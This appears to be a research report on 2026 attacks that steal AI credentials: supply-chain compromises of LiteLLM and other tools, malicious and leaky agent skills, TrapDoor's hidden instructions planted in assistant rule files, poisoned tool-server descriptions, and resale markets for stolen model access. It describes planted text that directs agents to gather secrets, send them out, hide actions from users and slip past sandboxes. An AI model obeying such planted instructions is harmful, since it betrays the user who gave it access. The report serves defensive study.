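A gateway is a concentrated target because a thief who breaks into one may get working keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others at once, whereas a single developer's key for one service only lets a thief run up charges on one account. The company's products probably depend on the gateway's keys, which can make them hard to cancel quickly. Heavy traffic through these keys is also normal, so extra use may take longer to notice.

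LiteLLM comes both as a gateway and as a package that developers build into their own programs. On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, attackers published an altered version, 1.82.7, on PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon after. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's notice, the malicious code searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and the tokens that control groups of servers. It sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

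The attackers uploaded the altered versions directly to PyPI and did not touch the public source code, so anyone who reviewed the code on GitHub before installing the package would have seen a clean copy. LiteLLM later compared the last 20 releases before the altered versions with the source and found that they matched.

Many LiteLLM gateways were unaffected. The official gateway image, a ready-made bundle that companies can run on their servers, pinned its packages to fixed versions and did not use the altered ones. LiteLLM's hosted service was also safe. People who had installed LiteLLM through Python's package installer without pinning the version were exposed, whether they ran it as a gateway or as part of another program. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* says that the attacker "got the keys to everything". That fairly describes what the malware looked for on a machine, but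 the attacker did not empty every LiteLLM gateway.

The attack appears to have started with another trusted tool, Trivy, an open-source scanner that developers use to find security flaws. According to BoostSecurity Labs, a group called TeamPCP took over an automated account belonging to the Trivy project and published a malicious release on 19 March. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. Projects that selected a version by its label could therefore have received malicious code without changing anything.

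*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes how the company's build system let the theft happen. The system did not pin the scanner to a fixed version, and it ran the scanner in the same environment that published releases. That environment contained long-lived publishing credentials for PyPI and other services, which the scanner did not need to read and check the code.

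The attack needed all of these weaknesses together. A pinned scanner would have stayed on a clean version. A scanner running in a separate environment would have had no access to publishing credentials, and a short-lived token would probably have expired before anyone could use it. LiteLLM has since started moving toward all of these protections. It replaced its exposed keys, paused new releases and brought in Google's Mandiant security team. It published its first release from a rebuilt publishing system on 30 March, less than a week after the attack.

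Like gateways, Braintrust's platform for testing and monitoring AI systems stores customers' AI keys so that it can call the models. According to SecurityWeek, Braintrust discovered on 4 May 2026 that hackers had got into one of its cloud accounts, and it told customers to replace their keys.

In October, an intruder also took 29 keys from Opik, a similar platform made by Comet, according to *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026). The intruder started from an inactive account without administrator rights, and Brinsa points to a flaw in Opik's settings for AI providers. Comet learned of the problem when an AI provider noticed unusual activity.

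### Nx Console, Mastra and the attacks of May 2026

Attackers also tampered with several other genuine tools in 2026. In May they published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for developers who use the build tool Nx, on Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace. Attackers had used Nx itself to collect credentials in 2025, and the extension was another route to the same users. Extensions mostly run on developers' own computers, which hold browser logins and AI tools as well as code, whereas packages often end up on build servers, as GitGuardian found in the Shai-Hulud 2 data.

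The same month, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages, including some from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. It also altered the official Python package on PyPI of Mistral AI, a French company that develops AI models. A second *Security Update* from LiteLLM explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and does not use the package. Using fewer packages reduces the number of accounts an attacker could steal to compromise a project.

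On 17 June, attackers published malicious versions of about 144 npm packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. The releases took 88 minutes, or about 37 seconds per package, so the attackers almost certainly used a script.

Large open-source projects often divide their code into many small packages and let one account or build system publish them all. This is convenient for the maintainers, but one stolen credential can put the whole collection at risk. The number of packages affected in the Mastra attack is consistent with the theft of such a credential, but is not enough to establish how the attackers got in.

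### How well the evidence supports the chains

In these attacks, someone steals a credential, uses it to tamper with a trusted tool, and then uses the tool to collect more credentials. Each round can give the attacker access to another project, so cleaning up one project may not end the campaign. However, some of the links between attacks are based on the victims' own investigations, and others are inferred from timing and style.

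| Link | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Someone misused Fireworks' internal credentials | Fireworks' own bulletins | Confirmed, but the original theft is unexplained |
| Fireworks exposed Cursor's key | Cursor's investigation | Stated as fact by Cursor |
| Credentials in agent traces led to Cursor's internal tools and then its marketplace | Cursor's investigation | Stated as fact by Cursor |
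| One intrusion lies behind the Cursor, Uber and Notion incidents | Each company points to Fireworks | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| The Trivy compromise exposed LiteLLM's publishing credentials | LiteLLM's account and the timing | Likely, with LiteLLM still hedging |
| The same group attacked Trivy and LiteLLM | Matching taunts and methods | Inferred by BoostSecurity Labs |

The steps of the attack inside Cursor are the best documented. The company could examine its own systems, and its account is unflattering, since it admits to storing unredacted credentials and sharing them with a supplier. But no outside investigator has published a full reconstruction, and Cursor has an interest in stressing that the attack began elsewhere.

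David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the Uber, Cursor and Notion cases. There may have been more than one, since Uber's data was taken on 7 October, before the second Fireworks intrusion, and neither Cursor nor Notion says which intrusion exposed its data. Fireworks links the activity to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to AI models. Cursor's update does not name a culprit, but if the same group was responsible, it may have intended the altered extension to collect more keys to sell.

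LiteLLM wrote in its notice that the breach "may be linked" to Trivy and that the attackers may have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. Dholakia and Jaff later explained the Trivy link in more detail, but still as their present understanding. Schaumann (2026) also writes in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, a message to a security mailing list, that the attack came "apparently" through Trivy. The explanation is convincing because it accounts for how the attackers obtained publishing credentials, and because the altered versions appeared only five days after the poisoned scanner.

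BoostSecurity Labs goes further and attributes both attacks to TeamPCP. After the LiteLLM theft, someone changed the description of a code repository to say that the group "owns" BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM. A similar taunt had appeared during the Trivy attack. The wording is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can copy a taunt. But whoever wrote this one had access to change the repository, and public boasting followed credential theft in both attacks.

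The move from Trivy to LiteLLM is the clearest example of the pattern's last step, in which the tampered tool steals credentials that open another project. The Cursor case lacks this step. The altered extension was meant to give the attacker access to developers' machines, but Cursor has not reported any thefts through it, and faults in the code make widespread theft unlikely.

The start of the Cursor attack chain is also unclear, because Fireworks has not explained how the attacker first got its internal credentials. They could have come from an infected package or extension, a phishing email, or a reused password.

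## AI agents: malicious skills and the credentials agents hold

The malicious extensions and packages described so far mostly stole credentials by running code on a developer's computer. AI agents give attackers another way to steal them, because agents act on written instructions. If an attacker puts instructions in something the agent reads, such as a skill, a tool's description or a project file, the agent may collect the secrets itself, using the file access and logins its user gave it.

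### What changes when an agent installs and runs the tools

Unlike a malicious package, which needs code, a malicious skill can put much of its attack into ordinary prose. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 632 harmful features in 157 malicious skills for *Do Not Mention This to the User*, and found 84% of them in the instruction file that the agent reads and only 8.5% in executable scripts. Some of the text urged the agent to hurry or to hide its actions from the user. Few of the attacks relied on text alone, though. The most common feature was fetching and running a program from somewhere else, which a written instruction can make an agent do as easily as a script can.

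The agent follows such instructions with its user's permissions. Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill therefore doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, because it can act through the services the agent is already logged in to. A thief who copies a session token usually has to use it from another computer, and the unfamiliar location might raise an alarm, but a hijacked agent uses the login from the user's own machine when the user expects activity.

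Agents also install software while they work. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) observes that a malicious package usually runs when someone installs or loads it, whereas a malicious skill acts while the agent is completing a task, so reading a credentials file can look like part of setting up a login. In one example from the paper, a skill named after Google Workspace had a "Prerequisites" section that linked to a helper program for the agent to download and run. This works like a phishing email, except that the target is an agent with access to a terminal. The person who asked for help with a document may never learn that the agent installed anything.

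### How many skills are malicious

Many skill stores find skills by crawling public code repositories and list them without reviewing them first. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two such stores, skills.rest and SkillsMP. They used pattern matching and a language model that read the instructions to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills. They ran each of these in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they could monitor, with fake API and SSH keys as bait. Two reviewers separately examined the 762 skills that had done something suspicious in the sandbox and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The stores removed all 157.

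Of those 157 skills, 107 (68%) tried to obtain credentials, such as by collecting keys from environment variables or opening password stores. In 58 skills, the same package collected credentials and sent data to an outside server. The others may have relied on a downloaded program to send the data. A single attacker, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, produced 54% of the malicious skills.

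Liu and colleagues call 157 a lower bound, and their follow-up check suggests the true number could be much higher. They rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed. About 2% were attacks the test had missed, which would add roughly 80 if the same share held for all 4,130. Another 93% contained triggers that did not fire during the 60-second test, so it is unknown what those skills would have done later.

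Guo and colleagues started from public reports of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official store, instead of testing the whole store. They then searched for more skills by the same accounts and recovered deleted ones from the history of the code repositories. Two reviewers checked each skill. They identified 703 malicious skills, of which 607 (86.3%) listed a fake prerequisite, a program that the user or agent supposedly had to install before the skill would work.

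Their classification puts only 33 of the 703 under credential theft, because it counts the fake-prerequisite skills as malware delivery, and this understates the threat to credentials. OpenSourceMalware examined 386 skills that attackers published on ClawHub between 31 January and 2 February, and found that their malware stole browser passwords, SSH credentials and cryptocurrency exchange API keys.

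Two accounts published 81% of the 703 skills. The method overstates this share somewhat, because finding one skill by an account led the researchers to the rest. A dozen of the skills targeted the agent itself. One changed the agent's settings so that every later session fetched code from the attacker, even if the user never used the skill again. Deleting the skill probably would not undo that change.

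The third study, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026), looked for malicious text in 134,934 skills from three stores, LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh. A small language model first ranked the passages in each skill by how strongly they drew its attention as instructions, and a larger model then judged the top five. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and agreed that 131 were malicious.

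Of the 131 malicious skills, 49 made little attempt to hide their purpose, and the researchers suspect that many of these were tests. The other 82 posed as ordinary tools; 35 of them mainly targeted credentials and 34 installed malware. One offered to prepare a project for deployment, then gathered every file likely to contain a secret and uploaded them to what it described as the team's shared storage.

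Security companies have published much larger numbers. *Trust No Skill* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a Unit 42 scan of 49,943 OpenClaw skills that compared what each skill claimed to do with what its code and instructions did. Unit 42 put 5% of them in its most dangerous group. It also cites an early finding by Bitdefender that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills Bitdefender analyzed carried malicious payloads. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that ESET examined 900,000 skills, and that the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026.

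| Source | Skills examined | What counted as malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two stores, January 2026 | Harmful behaviour in a test, confirmed by two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Guo and colleagues | Collected from public reports about ClawHub | Confirmed by two reviewers | 703 (no rate) |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 from three stores, 2026 | Would harm the user or agent, in the view of both reviewers | 131 (0.10%) |
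| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 from OpenClaw's store, early 2026 | A classifier predicted a multi-step attack | 2,490 (5.0%) |
| ESET, in Palmer | 900,000 from public repositories, first half of 2026 | ESET blocked it | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) |
| Bitdefender, in Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the platform's first weeks | Carried a malicious payload | About 17% |

Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 malicious skills among 30,228 from ClawHub, or 0.16%, while Wu and colleagues flagged 5% of skills in the same store, a rate about thirty times as high. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each study counted. Wu and colleagues never ran the skills, and they describe the flagged ones as candidates for review. Etteib and colleagues set their detector to raise few false alarms and largely excluded attacks in separate code files. They also excluded 80 offensive security tools and another 121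 skills that reviewers could not agree on. Counting all the disputed skills would have nearly doubled their total.

Totals drawn from one company's data can also differ widely. The security company Snyk (2026) announced 1,467 malicious payloads in agent skills, but Guo and colleagues report that the same research confirmed only 76 among 3,984 ClawHub skills. The larger number is 37% of 3,984, close to the 36% of skills in which Snyk reported prompt injection, so it probably includes every skill with some suspect feature.

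The date of a count matters because a few attackers upload malicious skills in bulk. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 for 27 January to 1 February. OpenSourceMalware, whose count ran one day later, found 386 in the larger of two waves. The malicious share of a store that is only weeks old can easily reach 17% during such a burst, then fall well below 1% after a clean-up and a few months of growth.

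Confirmed malicious skills therefore seem to make up a fraction of a percent of the large stores. The chance of installing one is probably higher, because attackers choose popular subjects and try to push their skills up the rankings. Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026) reported new cases on 30 November, though with few details.

### Skills that leak secrets by accident

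Skills leak credentials more often through developer negligence than through malice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, took a random 10% sample of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP in February 2026. They searched the 17,022 sampled skills for code and text that handled credentials, then tested 3,156 candidates in Claude Code with fake keys. They ran each candidate three times in ordinary use and three times with hostile text in the material it had to read. Three researchers reviewed the suspicious results and found 520 skills that leaked credentials, about 3% of the sample. In 437 of them, the developer's negligence caused the leak.

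The other 83 skills were malicious, or 0.5% of the sample. Liu and colleagues had found 0.19% on the same store a month earlier. Chen and colleagues ran each skill for longer and more often, and included skills that were no longer active, so the difference doesn't show that the store was getting worse.

The most common mistake was failing to remove test code that prints keys. Developers often make a program print its working values to check them, and in an ordinary program the output appears in a terminal window that only the developer sees. When an agent runs the program, the output goes into the model's context, the text that the model works from. Anyone who can influence the conversation may then be able to get the key by asking for it. This kind of exposure made up 1,007 of the 1,371 flaws that the researchers attributed to negligence, and it affected 352 skills.

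A secret in an agent's context is also sent to the company that runs the model, and it may remain in session records, like the agent traces from which an attacker took credentials in the Cursor incident.

Chen and colleagues conclude that 89.6% of the leaky skills were exploitable in normal execution, but their test results suggest a more cautious reading. In 237 of the 520 skills, the key leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and the skill failed when the agent read the hostile text. Calling those skills exploitable in normal execution means treating a visit to a web page prepared by an attacker as normal. Agents that browse the web do meet such pages, but the 89.6% figure overstates the risk for a user whose agent reads only trusted files.

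Developers had written a key or password directly into the published files of 107 skills, some of which also printed secrets. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI assistance in the project's history. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of all skills come from AI-assisted projects. By 2026, most probably did.

Published keys remained in more than 50 independent copies after developers had removed them from the original repositories. A developer who finds a key in a published skill therefore has to cancel it and create a new one, not just delete it.

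### Skills that turned malicious after people had installed them

A skill can pass every check on the day a user installs it and become malicious later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August 2026, describes the clearest case. On 2 July, an attacker copied the public source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organization with a nearly identical name. The copy included Paperclip's genuine skills, which began collecting installs on skills.sh, a store run by the cloud company Vercel. On 5 July the skill files were still clean, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

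By 11 July, the skills had reached eighth place on the store's trending list. That day, the attacker added a malicious setup guide to them. The guide described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and included an instruction to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials and the settings of AI coding tools. An agent that needed Paperclip for a task would have been sent to this guide.

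The attacker also published two lookalike packages on PyPI. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for about three weeks after the change, until Zenity Labs reported them. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, then removed them within 12 hours. Etteib and colleagues had flagged nothing on skills.sh in the scan they published in June, but the attacker didn't make the change until July.

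By 2 August, the family of skills showed more than 1.7 million installs, though Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a number of people. Each skill showed close to 300,000 installs, which suggests that users or their agents often installed them as a set, so the number of separate installations may have been nearer 300,000. Some of the installs also happened before 11 July, while the skills were still clean.

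TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, and that users have to delete installed copies themselves.

### TrapDoor and instructions for coding assistants

Attackers can also target an agent through a package unrelated to skills. In May 2026, the security company Socket found a campaign it named TrapDoor. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes more than 34 malicious packages, in over 384 versions, on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the registry for the Rust programming language. The packages posed as developer tools and security scanners, with names aimed at people who work on cryptocurrency or AI.

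Most of the theft was conventional. The malware took wallet keys, browser profiles, API keys, cloud credentials and GitHub tokens, and it used stolen SSH keys to reach other computers. The packages also planted altered versions of the project files that give Cursor and Claude Code their standing instructions. Text in these files, hidden from human readers, was meant to make the assistant look for sensitive files and send them out. SANDWORM_MODE had tried something similar in February with a malicious tool server.

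Socket called the part aimed at assistants experimental and said it might not work reliably with every model. MalSkillBench supports that doubt. Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills to test detection tools and checked in a sandbox whether each one worked. About 94% of those based on code did, compared with 76% of those based only on written instructions. The 76% overstates how often the written attacks succeeded, because the test also counted cases in which the model recognized the attack and refused.

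An attacker loses little by adding such instructions to a package that already steals credentials in the usual way. The instructions may also remain after the package is removed, as the settings that SANDWORM_MODE changed could, and a team that keeps its instruction files in a shared repository could pass them on to every colleague's assistant. Socket detected the packages a median of five minutes and 27 seconds after publication, but some versions were still available when Expert Insights reported on them.

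### Tool servers

Tool servers have a similar weakness. A server gives the model a written description of each tool, which the model uses to decide when to call it. Shen and colleagues note that MCP does not check these descriptions and that most monitoring systems do not show them. A malicious server can therefore influence an agent without any suspicious code, and it can change its descriptions after the user has approved it, much as the Paperclip skills changed after people installed them.

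Harmless tools can also become dangerous when combined. If an agent has one tool that reads public web pages and another that reads private files, hostile text on a page may lead the agent to use the second tool and send out what it finds. This happened in the 2025 GitHub case, when a malicious public issue led an agent to read private repositories.

Tool servers also have ordinary software flaws. In 2025, researchers disclosed one in mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to remote servers. A malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on the user's computer. Shen and colleagues put the number of developer environments exposed to it in the hundreds of thousands, which is not a count of actual attacks. Their list of 38 threats includes only attacks that someone has demonstrated, in a laboratory or in the wild, but it does not measure how often criminals use each one.

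### Protecting the credentials that agents use

These studies were designed to find attacks and leaks, so most of their evidence about defences is indirect. That evidence still helps in judging four common recommendations: keeping secrets out of the model's context and logs, giving each agent its own identity with narrow rights, isolating the agent, and having a person approve risky actions.

**Keeping secrets out of context and logs.** An agent can use a key without the model reading it. A separate program holds the key and adds it to a request after the model has written the rest, and a filter removes secrets from any output before the model receives it. Secrets leaked through program output in 394 of the 520 skills that Chen and colleagues identified, so a perfect filter could have closed the most common leak path. A real filter would help less because it would miss some secrets. Cursor's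 traces, for example, still contained credentials after the company had tried to remove them.

The measure protects much less against deliberate theft. Code in a malicious skill can read a key from the disk without the model's help, and 68 of the 520 skills sent credentials directly to an attacker. The separate program that holds the key therefore has to run where the agent's code cannot read its files.

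Most agents use their user's logins. An agent with its own account can have fewer rights than its user, and the owner can cancel the agent's access without locking the user out. The records also show which actions were the agent's. Short-lived tokens would limit how long a thief could use credentials stolen from the agent.

The case for giving agents narrow rights rests mainly on logic rather than experiments. In the GitHub case, a token that covered only the public repository could not have opened the private ones, whatever the agent had read, provided that GitHub enforces the limit. It is less clear how narrow a useful agent's rights can be, because a coding agent has to change code, and an attacker who controls it can change code too. Limiting an agent's rights also requires knowing what it can reach. In the Cursor incident, a read-only key opened files that contained more powerful credentials.

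Isolation limits what a malicious skill can steal. In the measurement studies, researchers ran thousands of suspicious skills in sandboxes that held only fake credentials, so the skills had no real keys to take. Developers can do the same by giving an agent a disposable environment that contains the current project and little else.

The protection weakens when the agent needs real access to do its job. According to Shen and colleagues, the GitHub attack got around ordinary sandboxing because the agent had the access that the attacker wanted. Limiting the addresses an agent can contact would stop a skill from sending keys to an unknown server, but not from posting them on a permitted site such as GitHub. The agent should also be unable to change its own restrictions, because four of the 82 hidden skills in Etteib and colleagues' study tried to get around sandboxes or other safety controls.

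**Human approval.** Attackers evidently see an attentive user as an obstacle. Liu and colleagues found 119 instances of text written to alter an agent's decisions, often to suppress warnings to the user. The deployment skill that uploaded project secrets was designed to run without asking for confirmation. This suggests that an approval step would stop some attacks, but these studies don't measure how many.

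The share is probably modest. Shen and colleagues list consent fatigue as a threat, meaning that people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading. The most common trick on ClawHub, a request to install a prerequisite, is also hard to spot from a prompt because it looks like a normal step. Some of the skills were written to persuade people as well as agents.

User approval is probably most useful for a few kinds of action, such as installing software, opening a credentials file or sending data to a new address. The request should show where a program comes from and who published it. Even then, to spot the fake copy of Paperclip, users would have had to notice three extra letters at the start of the publisher's name.

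## The market for stolen AI access

Fake tools, tampered packages and malicious skills can supply thieves with more AI keys than they need. Some thieves sell the stolen data as it is. Others connect the keys to a relay, whose customers use a model without knowing whose account they are using. Relays also use accounts that aren't stolen, such as fake sign-ups that collect free credits, so a low price alone doesn't show that a seller depends on stolen keys.

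### From LLMjacking to relays

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024 for using stolen credentials to access large language models (LLMs). *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who broke into a server running vulnerable web software, took cloud credentials from it, and used them to reach AI models in the victim's cloud account, including Anthropic's Claude. Their tools could check credentials for ten AI services. Some requests seemed to come from an open-source program that puts many accounts behind one address, which would have let the attackers sell access without handing over the credentials. Sysdig took this as a sign of a financial motive but didn't report seeing a sale.

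Brucato calculated that an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day in the worst case, with the thief using Claude 2 nonstop at Amazon's limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in four regions. Later in 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that LLM requests from such attacks had risen tenfold during July. Because that figure comes from one company's data, a few busy attackers could account for the increase.

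By 2026, stolen AI access had become a retail trade. Unit 42, which calls the theft "token jacking", describes relays with price lists, customer credits and automatic billing. Many run on the open-source program One API or its offshoot New API. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that both are legitimate tools for spreading requests across a pool of keys. The software works the same way whether the operator bought the keys or stole them.

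### How a relay works

Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* divides the trade into suppliers who collect accounts, relays that pool them, and customers, who include developers, students, companies and smaller resellers. Few people in the trade fill more than one or two of these roles. When an AI company bans a relay's accounts, suppliers can still provide new ones.

A customer pays the relay, receives a key that works only with that relay, and enters the relay's address in a tool such as Claude Code. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that for each request, the relay picks an account from its pool, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request and returns the answer. To the AI company, the request appears to come from the pooled account.

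Many customers come for the discounts. Others can't buy access directly. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, but relays there accept Alipay and WeChat. Relays also suit people who want to hide from the AI company and people who want a leading model's answers in bulk to train their own model.

Relay operators can undercut the official price because somebody else pays for much of the use:

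| Source of access | Why it is cheap for the relay | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen API keys, cloud credentials and session tokens | The bill goes to the owner | The owner, unless the provider forgives the charges |
| Accounts opened with stolen payment cards | The operator never pays | The cardholder, bank or provider |
| Free credits claimed through fake or bought accounts | The provider gives them away | The provider |
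| One subscription shared among many customers | A flat monthly fee buys far more use than the same money spent on the API | The provider |
| Unprotected chatbots and AI servers | Anyone who finds them can use them | Whoever runs them |

Only the sources in the table's first row depend on credentials taken from an AI customer. A relay can also make money after the sale by delivering a cheaper model, overstating the tokens used or selling its customers' conversations.

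### Free credits and shared accounts

Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examined two relays that told customers where their access came from. One of them, Poison Claude, said it pooled accounts with bonus credit from Amazon, which was offering new customers $100 to spend on AI models and another $100 for completing certain steps. Poison Claude charged 5% to 15% of the official price. At that rate a $100 credit would bring in only $5 to $15, so the operator must have been getting the accounts very cheaply. Okta thinks they probably came from fraudulent sign-ups. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users.

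The other relay, Ecomagent, also had fewer than 1,000 users and said it used credits meant for start-ups. Some Chinese operations are much larger. Qian cites a February 2026 report in which Anthropic described a single proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, Chinese AI companies were using such accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers.

People can get free access without a fake account by turning free AI websites and apps into APIs for other programs. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that do this. One let coding tools use the customer-service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle as their model. About 93% of the projects' repositories dated from 2026. The researchers traced 1,588 routes from these projects to a model, and 304 of the routes could choose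 or rotate among accounts, which lets an operator combine several free allowances.

Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 50 restricted passing access on to others. The study counts published code, so it doesn't show how many of these projects supply commercial relays. Many people probably run them only for themselves.

### Keys and sessions from infected computers

Criminals sell the data that infostealers collect as "logs", with one folder for each infected machine. Buyers can use software that searches the folders for logins to particular services, including AI services. Sellers give some logs away to attract subscribers. Okta analyzed one such batch, released on Telegram on 2 August 2026, which covered 5,871 machines in 162 countries. It counted the session tokens of ten companies that offer AI services:

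| Provider | Machines | Distinct session tokens | Not expired on 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) |
| Microsoft | 1,753 | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) |
| Anthropic | 404 | 561 | 164 (29%) |
| Amazon | 245 | 349 | 254 (73%) |
| Gamma | 154 | 160 | 131 (82%) |
| Notion | 86 | 90 | 79 (88%) |
| Character.ai | 34 | 38 | 31 (82%) |
| Cursor | 26 | 32 | 16 (50%) |
| Poe | 26 | 28 | 25 (89%) |
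| Pika AI | 20 | 20 | 17 (85%) |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for all their services, so a Google token may belong to someone who only reads email. Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens depends on counting tokens from these three companies. The figures for Anthropic tokens are better evidence of AI accounts at risk. They were found on about 7% of the machines, and 29% of the tokens had not expired.

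OpenAI is missing from the table because Okta counted OpenAI's encrypted login tokens separately. Okta found 2,937 encrypted tokens, most of them OpenAI's, and 555 signed tokens that probably belonged to AI logins. Of the signed and encrypted tokens, 1,843 had not expired.

An unexpired token can still fail, because the company whose employee lost it may have noticed the leak and reset the account, or may accept connections only from its own network. Okta's counts therefore show how many tokens a thief would try first, and the thief could probably open fewer accounts than that.

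API keys were much rarer. Okta found 24 working keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, about one for every 245 machines. The batch covered infected computers in general, and most computer users have no API key to steal. Sellers may also remove the valuable accounts before giving logs away for free. Logs from developers' machines would presumably contain more keys, since the data stolen by Shai-Hulud 2 held almost five secrets of various kinds per machine.

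### Keys left in published software

The security company Intezer searched VirusTotal, a service to which people upload files for malware checks, and found 647 distinct AI keys in 659 files (Fishbein, 2026, *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*). About 62% of the keys were for Gemini, mostly in Android apps whose developers had left the key inside. Intezer tested each key without sending a prompt, and about 99.5% did not work. The three that worked were all Gemini keys that developers had exposed by mistake.

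These samples show how developers leak keys by publishing them in apps. They provide little evidence of what thieves have for sale, because most of the files were neither malware nor stolen data. A few files may be exceptions. One Windows program contained keys for OpenAI, Replicate and Voyage, and Fishbein thinks this combination more likely came from a theft on a developer's machine. A pirated Italian dictionary app contained 20 Mistral keys and 15 Cohere keys.

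Fishbein suspects that AI companies scan VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel them. That is plausible, though many of the files were old enough that their keys could have expired or been replaced anyway. Fishbein also concludes that stolen or leaked keys give attackers almost no usable access, but the 0.5% survival rate supports this only for keys found in old public files, not for fresh keys taken from a newly infected computer.

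In the Unit 42 cases that ran up nearly $1 million in charges, relays began using the exposed keys within minutes. Investigators linked huge numbers of malicious requests in some of these cases to domains running New API. Unit 42 also describes thieves taking over a company's developer accounts, which lets them create new keys, remove billing limits and switch off usage alerts. Okta mentions an AI testing organization that lost $600,000 in AI credits after someone stole one of its API keys.

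### Unprotected servers and Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Some sellers look for AI servers that their owners have left open to the internet. The security company Pillar set up decoy servers of this kind, which recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day (Cohen and Fogel, 2026, *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*).

Cohen and Fogel used these sessions to trace a supply chain. Automated scanners located open servers, and on average two to eight hours later, computers linked to a marketplace tested which models the servers offered and how well they answered. The marketplace advertised more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, promoted itself on Discord and Telegram, and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

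The marketplace was real and its testers visited the decoys, but the claim that the access it sold came from the servers they found is an inference. Many open servers run open-weight models and can't supply Claude or GPT, so the marketplace would have needed another source for those, such as an open gateway. Fishbein's scan of about 4,500 AI servers found some gateways that let strangers use the gateway owners' live keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An intruder can run up charges on such a key without copying it.

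The count of 35,000 sessions also overstates the size of this operation. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign that was looking for exposed tool servers, apparently to get into companies' internal systems.

### How much of the market depends on stolen keys

Unit 42's investigations show that some relay traffic runs on stolen credentials, but nobody seems to have measured what share. Fireworks also links its intruder to a group that sells stolen AI access, and the paid tier of the JetBrains plugins probably ran on other users' keys.

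Unit 42 goes further and says that many relay operators turn to stolen credentials, arguing that they can't profit by reselling tokens bought at full price. That argument leaves out free credits, start-up grants and shared subscriptions, which let relays undercut the official price without stealing keys. Unit 42 also investigates break-ins, so it encounters the relays that use stolen keys. The two relays Okta describes may be misleading in the opposite direction, since sellers have reason to advertise bonus credits and keep quiet about theft. Qian relied on public discussions and informal conversations, and writes that even the share from stolen payment cards is difficult to verify.

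Stolen keys probably supply a larger share of resold usage than the number of relays using them would suggest. To get $1 million worth of use from $100 sign-up credits, an operator would need 10,000 accounts, while one company's key with a high limit might be enough. But a stolen key stops working once its owner notices. One seller of AI video accounts told Okta that an account he had created himself was better than a hacked one because it was less likely to be shut down. His reasoning is sound, though he had a history of cheating customers.

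Most likely, the market would exist without stolen keys and quickly absorbs any that appear. If so, better protection for developers' credentials would save victims a lot of money but would not put the relays out of business.

### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

A relay's customers can't directly check that an answer came from the model named. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that 187 research papers had used to access AI models. They tested three of the most popular, with eight models on each. They sent questions designed to tell models apart and compared the answers with those of known models.

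In 11 of the 24 tests (46%), the closest match was a different model from the one being sold. Only six of those 11 matched a weaker model, such as one service's GPT-4o-mini, which looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The other five matched a larger or newer model, or another version of the same one. One service's GPT-5-mini, for example, looked like GPT-5.

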